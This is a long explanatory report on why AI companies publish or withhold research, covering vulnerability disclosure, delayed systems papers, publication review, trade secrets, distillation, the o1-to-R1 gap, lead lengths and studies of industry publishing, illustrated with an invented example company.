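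Shorter deadlines put more pressure on the people who repair software, many of them volunteers. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who predicted that maintainers would "burn out and give up". According to its own figures, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026 and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. Many of the reports were recent, and some maintainers may have decided that a bug was not worth fixing. But Anthropic also admitted leaving some serious flaws unpublished after its own 90-day deadline had passed.

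Because of this backlog, anyone who judged the hacking ability of Anthropic's models from published flaws alone would have underestimated it, even though everyone involved was following a policy meant to protect the public. The models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by that date, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 94% of those as real. In an update on Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model for defensive work, Anthropic acknowledged that published flaws lag behind what AI models can already find. Quartz (2026) reported that partners had to keep their findings within the programme until Anthropic relaxed the rule in May 2026.

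Anthropic also publishes a hash for each flaw it finds while the flaw is still secret, so that it can later show what it knew. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the full description. Nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the description, or write a different description that produces the same hash. When Anthropic releases the details, anyone can run the formula and check that they match. The hash is weaker evidence of when Anthropic knew about the flaw, because the date beside it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. An outsider would need an old copy of the page to confirm that the hash existed by a given date. AI developers could use the same method to register a capability before announcing it, although a hash would show only that they had written the claim down, not that it was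 true.

### Systems that companies describe years later

Researchers in operating systems and databases seldom post preprints. Operating systems accounted for only a tiny fraction of the arXiv computer science preprints examined in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023). Researchers in both fields publish full papers in conference proceedings, so the scarcity of preprints isn't a sign of secrecy. Secrecy in these fields more often means delay, because the most advanced systems run in the data centres of a few large companies, which can choose when to describe them.

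Google, for example, used its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running neural networks, for about two years before publishing a detailed paper on it. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) explain in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that Google became worried in 2013 about the cost of speech recognition. The company calculated that its data centres would have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Engineers designed, built and installed the chip in 15 months, and Google began using it in 2015. Google announced the chip in May 2016 but revealed little about how it worked until the paper appeared at a computer architecture conference in June 2017.

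Jouppi and colleagues' paper on Google's TPU is unusually informative. It describes the chip's main components and instructions, and reports that the chip ran Google's programs about 15 to 30 times faster than an Intel processor and an Nvidia chip of the same period, though it gives the size of the silicon die only as at most half that of the Intel processor. Competitors learned a great deal from the paper, but it compared hardware from 2015, and Google had announced a second version of the TPU by the time of the conference.

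Because of the delay, researchers outside Google had no easy way of knowing which neural networks its TPUs were running. Jouppi and colleagues report that most designers of such chips had been concentrating on convolutional networks, the type then standard for analysing images. Although papers on convolutional networks were plentiful, these networks made up just 5% of the neural-network work on the TPUs. Simpler networks accounted for 61%, and networks for sequences such as speech and text for 29%. Many outside researchers were therefore speeding up programs that mattered little to one of the largest users.

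### Why outsiders cannot test some systems

The strongest systems for recommendation, self-driving and trading depend on private data. They also have a problem that more data would not fully solve: past records do not show what would have happened with a different system.

Suppose a video service gives an academic a log of everything its users watched last month. The log shows how they responded to the existing system's recommendations, but not how they would have responded to recommendations from the academic's system. Statistical corrections help, but the convincing test is to give each system to a random group of real users, which only the company can do. Similarly, a driving log can't show how the driver behind would have reacted if a new program had braked sooner. In trading, a large order can itself move the price, so past prices don't show exactly what the order would have earned.

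Company papers about recommendation and advertising often explain a new method and report that it increased clicks or sales by some percentage in a live test. Readers can learn from the method, but they can't check the percentage. Even when a company releases code, outsiders may still be unable to check its results. When Twitter published much of the code for its recommendation system in 2023, it held back the training data and model weights, so outsiders could see which kinds of signal the system considered but couldn't reproduce a user's feed.

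Robotics is more mixed. A university can build or buy a robot arm, so other laboratories can often repeat an experiment. ICRA, one of the main conferences, published 771 papers in 2017, more than any other conference in Sutton and Gong's detailed comparison. Research on self-driving cars is harder to repeat, because a university cannot run thousands of cars on public roads. Self-driving companies have released samples of their sensor data, which help academics train and compare programs but don't show how often a company's full system makes a mistake, or in what circumstances. A passenger in a driverless taxi can see that it works, but can learn little from one uneventful journey about accidents that happen once in millions of miles.

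Trading firms have an even stronger reason for silence, because a trading method loses value when other people use it. A firm might notice that a certain pattern of orders tends to come before a rise in a share's price, and profit by buying when it sees the pattern. If competitors learn the pattern, they will buy too, the price will rise sooner, and most of the profit will disappear. A search company's ranking method would still find web pages if it leaked, although the company might lose customers.

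There is little direct evidence of what these firms have achieved. Kahn (2019), in *The emerging disconnect between business and academic interests in A.I*, reported that big banks and hedge funds were recruiting new PhDs at that year's NeurIPS. This shows that they wanted people who could do advanced AI research, but not that they had overtaken public research. A hedge fund might well have the world's best model for predicting certain prices. A model could do that without being able to write a program or hold a conversation, so even clear proof of its success would be weak evidence of hidden general-purpose AI.

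### What predicts openness

Comparing these subfields suggests five factors that affect how much researchers publish. The first is whether readers can check a result without the artefact. Readers can check a theorem from the paper alone, so they would not accept one without a proof. Checking a claim about a recommendation system requires the system and its users, so reviewers usually settle for a description and some numbers.

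Publication habits also depend on whether rivals can copy the result from the product. A company that sells a device containing a secret cipher gives its customers access to the design, so secrecy offers little lasting protection. A ranking system or a TPU stays in the company's data centres, where competitors can't take it apart. Language models fall in between because competitors can imitate some of a closed model's abilities through distillation.

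Private data may lead a company to publish more papers while making those papers harder to reproduce. If a platform's advantage lies mainly in its records of what millions of people clicked on, it can publish a new algorithm without losing that advantage, because competitors who copy the algorithm still won't have the records. Publishing also helps it recruit. Privacy concerns can prevent a company from releasing data even when it has no competitive reason to withhold it.

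The more directly a result earns money, the stronger the case for secrecy, and trading is the extreme example. But some customers pay for openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that buys a model may have to tell its regulator what data the model was trained on, while people using a free chatbot rarely ask. The three companies also weren't competing to have the most capable model, so they probably had less to lose by explaining how theirs worked.

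Finally, researchers may withhold a result because it could do harm. Security researchers can stop withholding a flaw once users have installed the fix, because the flaw is then much less dangerous. AI developers have no equivalent point for a model that is good at finding flaws in general, because no single software update would remove the need to restrict it. In November 2026 OpenAI limited its cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

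The factors often coincide, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. Language research offers a partial test because its norms changed within a few years. Between 2019 and 2023, the difficulty of checking a language model's results, or of copying a model from its outputs, changed little. But by 2023 chatbots had become valuable products, and developers were more worried about misuse. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, and cited both competition and safety as reasons. The timing suggests that money, fear of harm or both can overturn an open norm quickly. It doesn't show how much each contributed, and a company has an obvious reason to emphasise safety.

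### Are vision and language really the open fields?

From about 2012 to 2022, vision and language researchers mostly published their best work, while the frontier in other areas of AI was mostly hidden. Academics and companies competed on public benchmarks and published the methods that won. Jouppi and colleagues, for example, could show the progress of neural networks by citing published papers in which the error rate in an image-recognition competition fell from 26% to 3.5%. Google published its language model BERT in 2018 along with the code and weights. Google's TPU and advertising systems, and the models inside trading firms, were much less visible at the time.

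AI companies moved away from open publication gradually. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mixture of its training data, but the company kept the weights and sold access to the model. The GPT-4 report three years later omitted those details too. In February 2024, OpenAI introduced its video model, Sora, with a technical report that left out the details of how the company had built it.

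By 2025 the impression was clearly wrong about the leading models. Wan and colleagues scored each company on 100 indicators of what it disclosed about its main model, including the data and computing power used to build it, the model itself, and its use after release. The average score was about 41, and the companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used the models and with what effects. Midjourney, which makes image and video generators, and xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, each scored 14. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August without publishing its size or its architecture, which is how the network's parts are arranged.

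The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but that drop probably overstates how much secrecy increased. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and added companies, a caveat that also appears in Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The 2024 edition relied on reports that companies prepared for it, and many companies disclosed new information in them. In 2025, six of the 13 companies did not submit a report, so the researchers had to search for public information themselves.

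Some of the changes are harder to attribute to new indicators. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not, though it was still one of the most open companies. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-last in 2025. The new indicators might have changed their order slightly, but are unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

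Companies produced most of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Developers most often released these models through an interface that lets customers send requests without receiving the weights, and they rarely shared the training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the ten best language models on one widely used index on 1 September. The top four were closed and the next four had open weights. In November, PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, another closed model, at the top of the same index.

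Open-weight models are a limited exception, because downloading one reveals its architecture but not its training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for a full account of the training data, but Mozilla found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included one. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, an average score of only 30. Mozilla also describes a fuller disclosure by a Swiss public consortium, which released a language model's weights, data and training code. The consortium trained the model on public supercomputers and had no competitive lead to protect.

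Outside vision and language, how much frontier work is hidden varies by field. Researchers in theory and academic cryptography have always published their best results, out of necessity or conviction. Systems research is partly hidden, as companies often publish late, and trading research is largely hidden.

Machine learning probably still seems open because vision and language researchers publish so many papers. But most of these papers come from people who don't build the leading commercial models. Machine learning had one of the highest rates of sharing on arXiv in 2017, yet many of its leading developers now disclose little about their main products.

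## How companies withhold research and how it gets out

Companies have published useful methods for decades, even though this gives the methods to competitors for free. Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022), in *Why do firms publish?*, reviewed 164 studies of company publishing and identified five incentives: getting access to outside knowledge, attracting and keeping researchers, supporting patent strategy, building a reputation and selling products.

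### Why companies publish, and why they stop

Recruiting is probably the most important of these in AI. Researchers who trained at universities expect to be judged on their papers, and someone who publishes nothing for three years has little to show the next employer. Companies that let their scientists publish also tend to pay them less, which suggests that scientists will accept a lower salary to be able to publish.

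Papers may also impress investors. *Corporate Science, Innovation, and Firm Value* compares the accounts, patents and publications of US firms and reports that publications raised market value, though it is hard to rule out that well-run companies simply publish more. Rotolo and colleagues also describe a defensive motive. Only new inventions can be patented, so a company can stop a rival from patenting a method by publishing it first.

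Publishing can also turn a company's own method into a standard. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI models to outside data and software. OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year, so developers could use tools built for one company's models with another's. The protocol is a specification, not a research result, but a company can publish research for the same reason. It gives up exclusive use and gains a market that is already compatible with its products.

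The Chinese technology company Alibaba has used open-weight models to attract outside work. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports the company's own count of more than 300,000 models that other people have built on its Qwen family. Alibaba earns nothing directly from most of them. But *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports its chief executive's argument that developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud computing, which Alibaba sells, for their finished products.

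Companies stop publishing when rivals would gain too much. Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helped OpenAI build the GPT models that later threatened Google's business. In early 2024 Albergotti asked the head of a major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, and the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Companies also withhold some work because it could help people do harm.

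### When withholding pays

A company benefits commercially from withholding a method when the monthly value of its lead, multiplied by the number of months before rivals would learn the method anyway, exceeds the benefit of publishing.

Suppose that Fernhill, the invented company from earlier sections, expects its training method to bring in an extra $10 million a month while nobody else has it. Its managers think rivals will work out the method in six months. They estimate that publishing a paper now would be worth $20 million, mainly for recruiting and reputation. Six months of secrecy would be worth $60 million, so Fernhill withholds the method. If the method brought in only $2 million a month, secrecy would be worth $12 million and it would do better to publish.

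| Fernhill's method | Monthly value of the lead | Months before rivals learn it | Value of withholding | Benefit of publishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major improvement | $10 million | 6 | $60 million | $20 million | Withhold |
| Minor improvement | $2 million | 6 | $12 million | $20 million | Publish |
| Major improvement that leaks quickly | $10 million | 1 | $10 million | $20 million | Publish |

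As the last row shows, secrecy gains Fernhill very little if a leak will give rivals the method within a month, so it may as well publish and take the credit. With these numbers, Fernhill should withhold the major improvement only if it can keep it secret for more than two months, and the minor one only if it can do so for more than ten.

Fernhill can also wait and then publish. If a paper that comes out six months late is still worth $15 million, Fernhill gets $60 million from the lead and $15 million from the paper, which is more than it would get by publishing now or never publishing. But if somebody else publishes first, the late paper is worth almost nothing.

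Real companies can't estimate these numbers with much confidence, and the rule leaves some things out. Rivals need time to use a published method, so publishing doesn't end a lead immediately. Decision-makers may also disagree about the numbers, since a researcher gets most of the benefit of a paper and a product manager gets most of the benefit of a lead.

### Publication review

The most direct way to withhold research is to make employees ask permission to publish it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made permission harder to get. Seven current and former researchers described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, according to Slashdot's summary, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several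 colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or papers that made its Gemini models look worse than others. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, researchers could not publish some papers at all.

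A six-month delay fits the rule above, because it protects a new method while it is most valuable and still lets the researchers publish eventually. Withholding unflattering comparisons, by contrast, gives Google no technical lead, but it leaves outsiders who rely on the company's papers with too favourable a picture of Gemini.

These accounts come from a few anonymous people, some of whom had left DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind at the time, has since confirmed the general trend they describe. He said in an interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) that commercial pressure meant some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. He didn't describe the review process or say how many papers it had stopped.

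### Technical reports without the method

A company can also publish a long report about a model without saying how it made the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023. By 2026 this was normal for leading closed models.

One sign of this secrecy is missing data on how much computing power companies use to train their models. Spring 2026 data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, give no figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They do give a figure of about 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights on 24 April, one day after GPT-5.5 came out. A common rule of thumb for estimating this figure is to multiply a model's size by the amount of text in its training data, and then by six. Anyone can do this for a model whose developer publishes both numbers, but not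 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI could publish the missing figure, though its absence from the database doesn't prove that the company refused to provide it.

### Trade secrets, contracts and notice periods

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for about 20 years in return for publishing the invention. Patents are poorly suited to many AI training methods, because a patent holder would struggle to prove that a rival was using the method inside its own data centre. Trade secret protection requires no publication and has no time limit. To qualify, companies typically restrict access to files and make employees sign confidentiality agreements.

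American law lets a company sue someone who steals a method or breaks a promise to keep it secret, but not someone who discovers it independently or works it out from a lawfully obtained product. If a rival finds Fernhill's method through its own experiments, Fernhill has no claim, even if the rival tried them only because Fernhill had announced a high score.

Confidentiality agreements can stop departing researchers from taking documents, but not from remembering which experiments failed. It is also hard to separate a former employer's secrets from a researcher's own skill. Companies do sometimes punish breaches. OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling confidential information, according to an Axios report relayed by 72news.ru in *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026).

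Some contracts restrict criticism as well as technical secrets. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had just left Google DeepMind in Britain, posted a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, and wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever". IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive then told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google also removed the lifetime restriction for new employees, but didn't change existing contracts. British law already voids such a term where it would stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure, such as one about a danger to health and safety, but an employee who doesn't know this or can't afford a dispute may still stay silent.

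Notice periods delay the loss of knowledge. In Britain an employer can pay a departing researcher to stay at home for several months before joining a competitor. If Fernhill's lead is worth $10 million a month, paying a researcher $500,000 to stay at home for six months is cheap, provided that nobody else reveals the method. Many of the leading AI companies are based in California, where this is harder because state law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor.

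### Apple's partial opening

Very strict secrecy can have drawbacks, as it did at Apple. BuzzFeed News (2017) interviewed a dozen AI experts about the company, including a former computer vision engineer who had worked there when it was at its most secretive. He said that in a team of ten, Apple might tell only five people about a project, and that two colleagues at neighbouring desks could each have information the other lacked. Someone who leaves such a team can reveal only part of a project, but the engineer found it discouraging to work without knowing what the work was for.

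Secrecy also made it harder to hire people. One researcher said Apple had tried to recruit a friend without giving him even a vague idea of what he would do. Yuhuai Wu, a doctoral student whom Apple had also approached, worried that other researchers would no longer see his work if he went there.

Apple responded by hiring Russ Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as its first director of AI research. In December 2016 he announced at a leading machine-learning conference that the company would start publishing. Apple launched a research blog in July 2017, and that year an Apple paper won a best-paper award at the computer vision conference CVPR. But BuzzFeed News could find only four Apple papers on arXiv, and the blog credited teams instead of naming researchers, which did little for their careers. An anonymous professor dismissed one post, on handwriting recognition,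 as bragging from which "it is impossible to actually learn anything".

Apple has become more open since then, especially about models too small to compete with the leading ones. In 2024 it released OpenELM, a family of small language models, with their weights and training code. The same year it published a report on the models behind Apple Intelligence, a set of features on its phones and computers. The report described the training in some detail and gave the size of the model that runs on the phone, but not the size of the larger one on Apple's servers.

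### Companies that still publish their methods

DeepSeek is the clearest example of a competitive company that publishes its methods. Its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 describes the model's architecture and training process, and gives the number of chip-hours used for the final training run. DeepSeek also released the weights, but not the training data.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, goes further. It has released the weights, training data and code for its OLMo language models, along with intermediate versions saved during training, so outsiders can study how a model changes as it learns. Ai2's purpose is to publish, and it has no product lead to protect, so under the rule the monthly value of its lead is close to zero.

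Chinese companies released so many open-weight models in 2025 that they seemed to have settled on openness. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had argued for closed models, released its Ernie 4.5 models openly that June. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* attributes Baidu's change to pressure from successful open competitors.

In spring 2026 some Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from open releases. Alibaba had already withheld the weights of its leading model, Qwen3-Max, in September 2025, and Jordamøn reports that the company released three more closed models within three days around the start of April. Alibaba promised to keep releasing open models in "developer-friendly sizes" but to reserve the most capable ones for paying customers. Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, also made GLM-5-Turbo a closed model. ChinaTalk's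 *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the change to a shortage of money, since Chinese developers have far less investment than American ones and the goodwill they earn from open releases does not pay for chips.

But other Chinese companies didn't follow. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with open weights on 20 April, and DeepSeek did the same with V4 four days later, according to Epoch AI's data. Thorbecke argued at the time, in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, that Alibaba was not representative of Chinese companies and that giving up openness could hurt them more than keeping it. In August Alibaba itself announced that it would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model yet, within about a week, the state-owned Global Times reported (Zhang 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*).

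Chinese AI companies did not generally close off their models in the first eight months of 2026. Alibaba withheld its best models for most of a year and then announced that it would release one. Each company seems to be deciding model by model, much as the rule would predict.

### How methods escape

Withheld research probably gets out mainly through researchers who change jobs. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, compares the market for AI researchers, including their pay, to a professional sports draft. People at leading laboratories tended to tell Albergotti that secrecy was not slowing AI down, because researchers change jobs so often that the companies might as well publish. Hassabis thinks secrecy does slow progress. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European start-up, took a similar view when the DeepMind restrictions became public, according to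 The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

Both sides could be right about different people. Job moves spread a method among the few companies that can afford to hire from one another, but do little to bring it to university departments or small companies. A method can therefore be common knowledge at five companies and secret from almost everyone else.

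Companies also reveal information through their products. In 2024 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities showed that they could find the exact size of an internal layer in two older OpenAI models by sending carefully chosen queries, for under $20. OpenAI then changed its interface to make this harder. Customers can sometimes identify the model behind a product. In March 2026 Cursor, a programming software company, disclosed that its Composer 2 model was partly built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Thorbecke, this confirmed long-running speculation.

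Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. DeepSeek openly demonstrated this with its own R1 model. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, to train much smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, which then became considerably better at mathematics. Most AI companies forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models, but a question sent for distillation can look just like any other.

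Research also gets out through theft. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Model weights can leak too. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

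The last route is independent discovery. Rival laboratories often try the same ideas because they read the same papers, buy similar chips and employ people with similar training.

### From o1-preview to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that worked through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and that the results improved with more training and with more time spent on each question. It did not publish the details of the training method. It also showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, partly to keep competitors from copying it.

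DeepSeek demonstrated a model of the same kind on 20 November. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, with open weights and a paper that explained how it had trained the model. The company had given its base model problems in mathematics and programming, checked the answers automatically and rewarded the correct ones. The model developed long chains of reasoning without anybody writing examples first, although DeepSeek added some examples in the final version to make the text easier to read. R1's reported scores were close to those of the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released only in December.

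R1 was released 130 days after o1-preview, or a little over four months. If the advantage from Fernhill's $10 million method had lasted that long, withholding it would have been worth about $43 million, still more than twice the benefit of publishing. Withholding the $2 million method would have earned less than $9 million.

It is less clear how DeepSeek did it than when. Independent work explains at least part of it, because in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out, the company had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. OpenAI's announcement would have confirmed that the approach was worth a large investment. In January 2025, OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included text written by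 OpenAI's models. Since OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, distillation alone is unlikely to explain R1.

### How long leads last

R1 is only one case, and an unusually fast one on some measures. Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind, on average, from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and counted back to the last date when no model was clearly better. The average lag was four months, or eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

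The measured lag depends on what counts as "clearly better", because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the samples, which is a generous test. When it required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so leads may have lengthened slightly.

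The choice of benchmark makes an even bigger difference. In 2026, open-weight models were about four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises the scores without improving the models as much at other tasks. The private figure is therefore probably closer to the gap a user would notice, though it comes from fewer tests, some of which are only partly private.

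None of these figures measures how far ahead a secret model might be. They measure the lag from when a closed model gets a public score, and a model that its developer never releases usually has no score. Suppose Fernhill's model could solve its proofs in March, Fernhill announced this in September, and an open-weight model matched it the following January. The measured lag would be four months, but Fernhill would have had the capability for ten. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low partly because leading companies don't always release their most capable models.

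Release dates can also make a company look further behind than it is. A company that releases an open-weight model in January has probably been using it since at least December, so its researchers caught up before the public could tell. A developer may also lag in capability but not in knowledge, because it knows exactly how a rival's model works but lacks the chips to build one.

### How much of a lead is "secret sauce"?

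Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate private technique from computing power. They collected 809 language models that developers had released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then split each model's score into parts:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

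Log-odds rescale percentages so that scores near 0% or 100% don't distort the result. The period effect measures progress that all developers shared, and the company effect measures any constant advantage one developer has over others with the same computing power. The remainder is specific to each model.

Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into an equivalent multiple of computing power. The period effect for the newest models was 0.69, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much computing power to match a typical model from two years later. The company factors ranged much more widely. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used its computing power 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

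Differences between companies explained 14–18% of the variation between models overall. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attributed 80–90% of performance to computing power. They compared Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start of their period, with GPT-4.5, the best at the end. Llama 2 70B scored 30% and GPT-4.5 scored 85%. They also compared early and late examples of the smallest models that could score about 15%.

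| Source of the change, in log-odds | Best model, early to late | Smallest model scoring about 15%, early to late |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The increase in computing power alone accounts for more than the whole improvement in the best models, because GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much and used it rather inefficiently. Among small models, private techniques and shared progress together made up for a 50-fold cut in computing power. Secret methods seem to have done more to reduce the computing power models need than to improve the best ones.

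The 14–18% may not be the total value of secrets. A technique that a company used for only one model would show up in the remainder, which covers 47% of the differences. If all the leading companies had learned the same trick from one another's former employees, it would count as shared progress though none had published it. Mertens and colleagues also had to rely on outside estimates of computing power for GPT-4.5 and other large closed models, but computing power remained the main driver at the frontier when they left those models out.

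The study's biggest limitation is that it excluded reasoning models such as o1, because the researchers couldn't measure the computing power these models use while answering. In a check that included ten of these models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor. The study is therefore least informative about the kind of method that OpenAI tried hardest to hide in 2024.

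If computing power matters this much, a leading company loses little to universities and start-ups by publishing a method, because they couldn't afford to use it at full scale. It has more to lose to the few rivals with similar numbers of chips. Among these companies, even a modest advantage in technique could decide who has the best model. These rivals are also the most able to hire the people who know how the technique works.

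## What publication records show about industry's openness

If companies have been withholding more of their AI research, their researchers might be publishing fewer papers or giving less detail about the main products. Several groups have looked for such changes in the public record. They couldn't see what companies withheld, so each counted something public instead, and their answers depend a good deal on what they counted.

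### Start-ups that rarely publish

John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of published research, co-wrote *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a July 2026 preprint about private AI start-ups that investors value at $1 billion or more. More than half of these companies had never led a scientific paper, and all of them together produced about one in 1,000 of the AI papers published in 2025.

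This makes AI companies look almost absent from science, but the sample of unicorns excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta, which are among the largest corporate publishers, because they are publicly traded. Many unicorns probably also build applications on other companies' models and have little research to publish or keep secret.

The scientific literature also omits much of what AI companies make public, because they now announce a lot of their work in blog posts and technical reports. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, point out that Meta released its LLaMA report only on arXiv and that OpenAI used its own website for ChatGPT. Counting such documents would raise the start-ups' totals. But blog posts don't require outside review, and some explain very little, which was the complaint of the professor who dismissed Apple's post on handwriting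 recognition. The one-in-1,000 figure is a fair measure of how little these start-ups submit to scientific checking, but it understates how much they disclose.

### When the count rises and the share falls

A company's number of papers and its share of all papers can move in opposite directions. Suppose Fernhill, the invented company from earlier sections, publishes at a single, fast-growing conference.

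| Year | Fernhill's papers | All papers at the conference | Fernhill's share | Fernhill's papers on how it trains its main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20 | 2,000 | 1.0% | 5 |
| 2025 | 30 | 5,000 | 0.6% | 0 |

Fernhill published 50% more papers in 2025, but its share of all papers fell by 40% because everyone else's output grew faster. A reader could conclude that the company became more open or less open, depending on which figure they used. Fernhill also stopped explaining how it trains its main model, a change that neither figure reflects.

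In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) examined all 56,800 main-conference papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS between 2014 and 2024. The yearly total rose from 1,206 to 12,026 over that period. They used a Google language model to read each paper and record whether at least one author worked in industry. The share of experimental papers with an industry author was higher in 2024 than in 2014, but it had dropped noticeably since a peak between 2018 and 2021.

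Coakley and colleagues' inference that companies now publish fewer papers at these conferences doesn't follow from industry's falling share. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so industry's number of papers would have fallen only if its share had dropped by more than about 45%.

Gnewuch and Ruas counted funding instead of authorship at ten conferences up to 2022. They used Scopus, a commercial database that takes funders' names from each paper's acknowledgements. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The peak came at roughly the same time as the one Coakley and colleagues found, but the two samples share four conferences, so neither result independently confirms the other.

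Gnewuch and Ruas treat their percentages as minimums, since authors sometimes forget to name a funder. The method probably also misses many papers by company employees, who seldom list their own employer as a funder. The percentages may therefore reflect how much companies support university research as much as how open they are about their own work. The data also exclude NeurIPS, which wasn't in the version of Scopus they used. They end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can't show what happened once the commercial race began.

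### Did companies move to preprints?

Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies have been leaving conferences for cheaper and faster outlets. If so, industry's share of papers might decline less on arXiv than at conferences. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected about 127,000 preprints from arXiv's artificial intelligence category from 2021 to 2025. They used a small OpenAI model to classify the papers by their authors' employers as academic, industry, mixed or unknown. The model's labels matched a human check for 93% of a 100-paper test set.

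| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 12,520 | 44,832 |
| Industry only | 729 (6%) | 2,594 (6%) |
| Mixed academic and industry | 2,528 (20%) | 7,441 (17%) |
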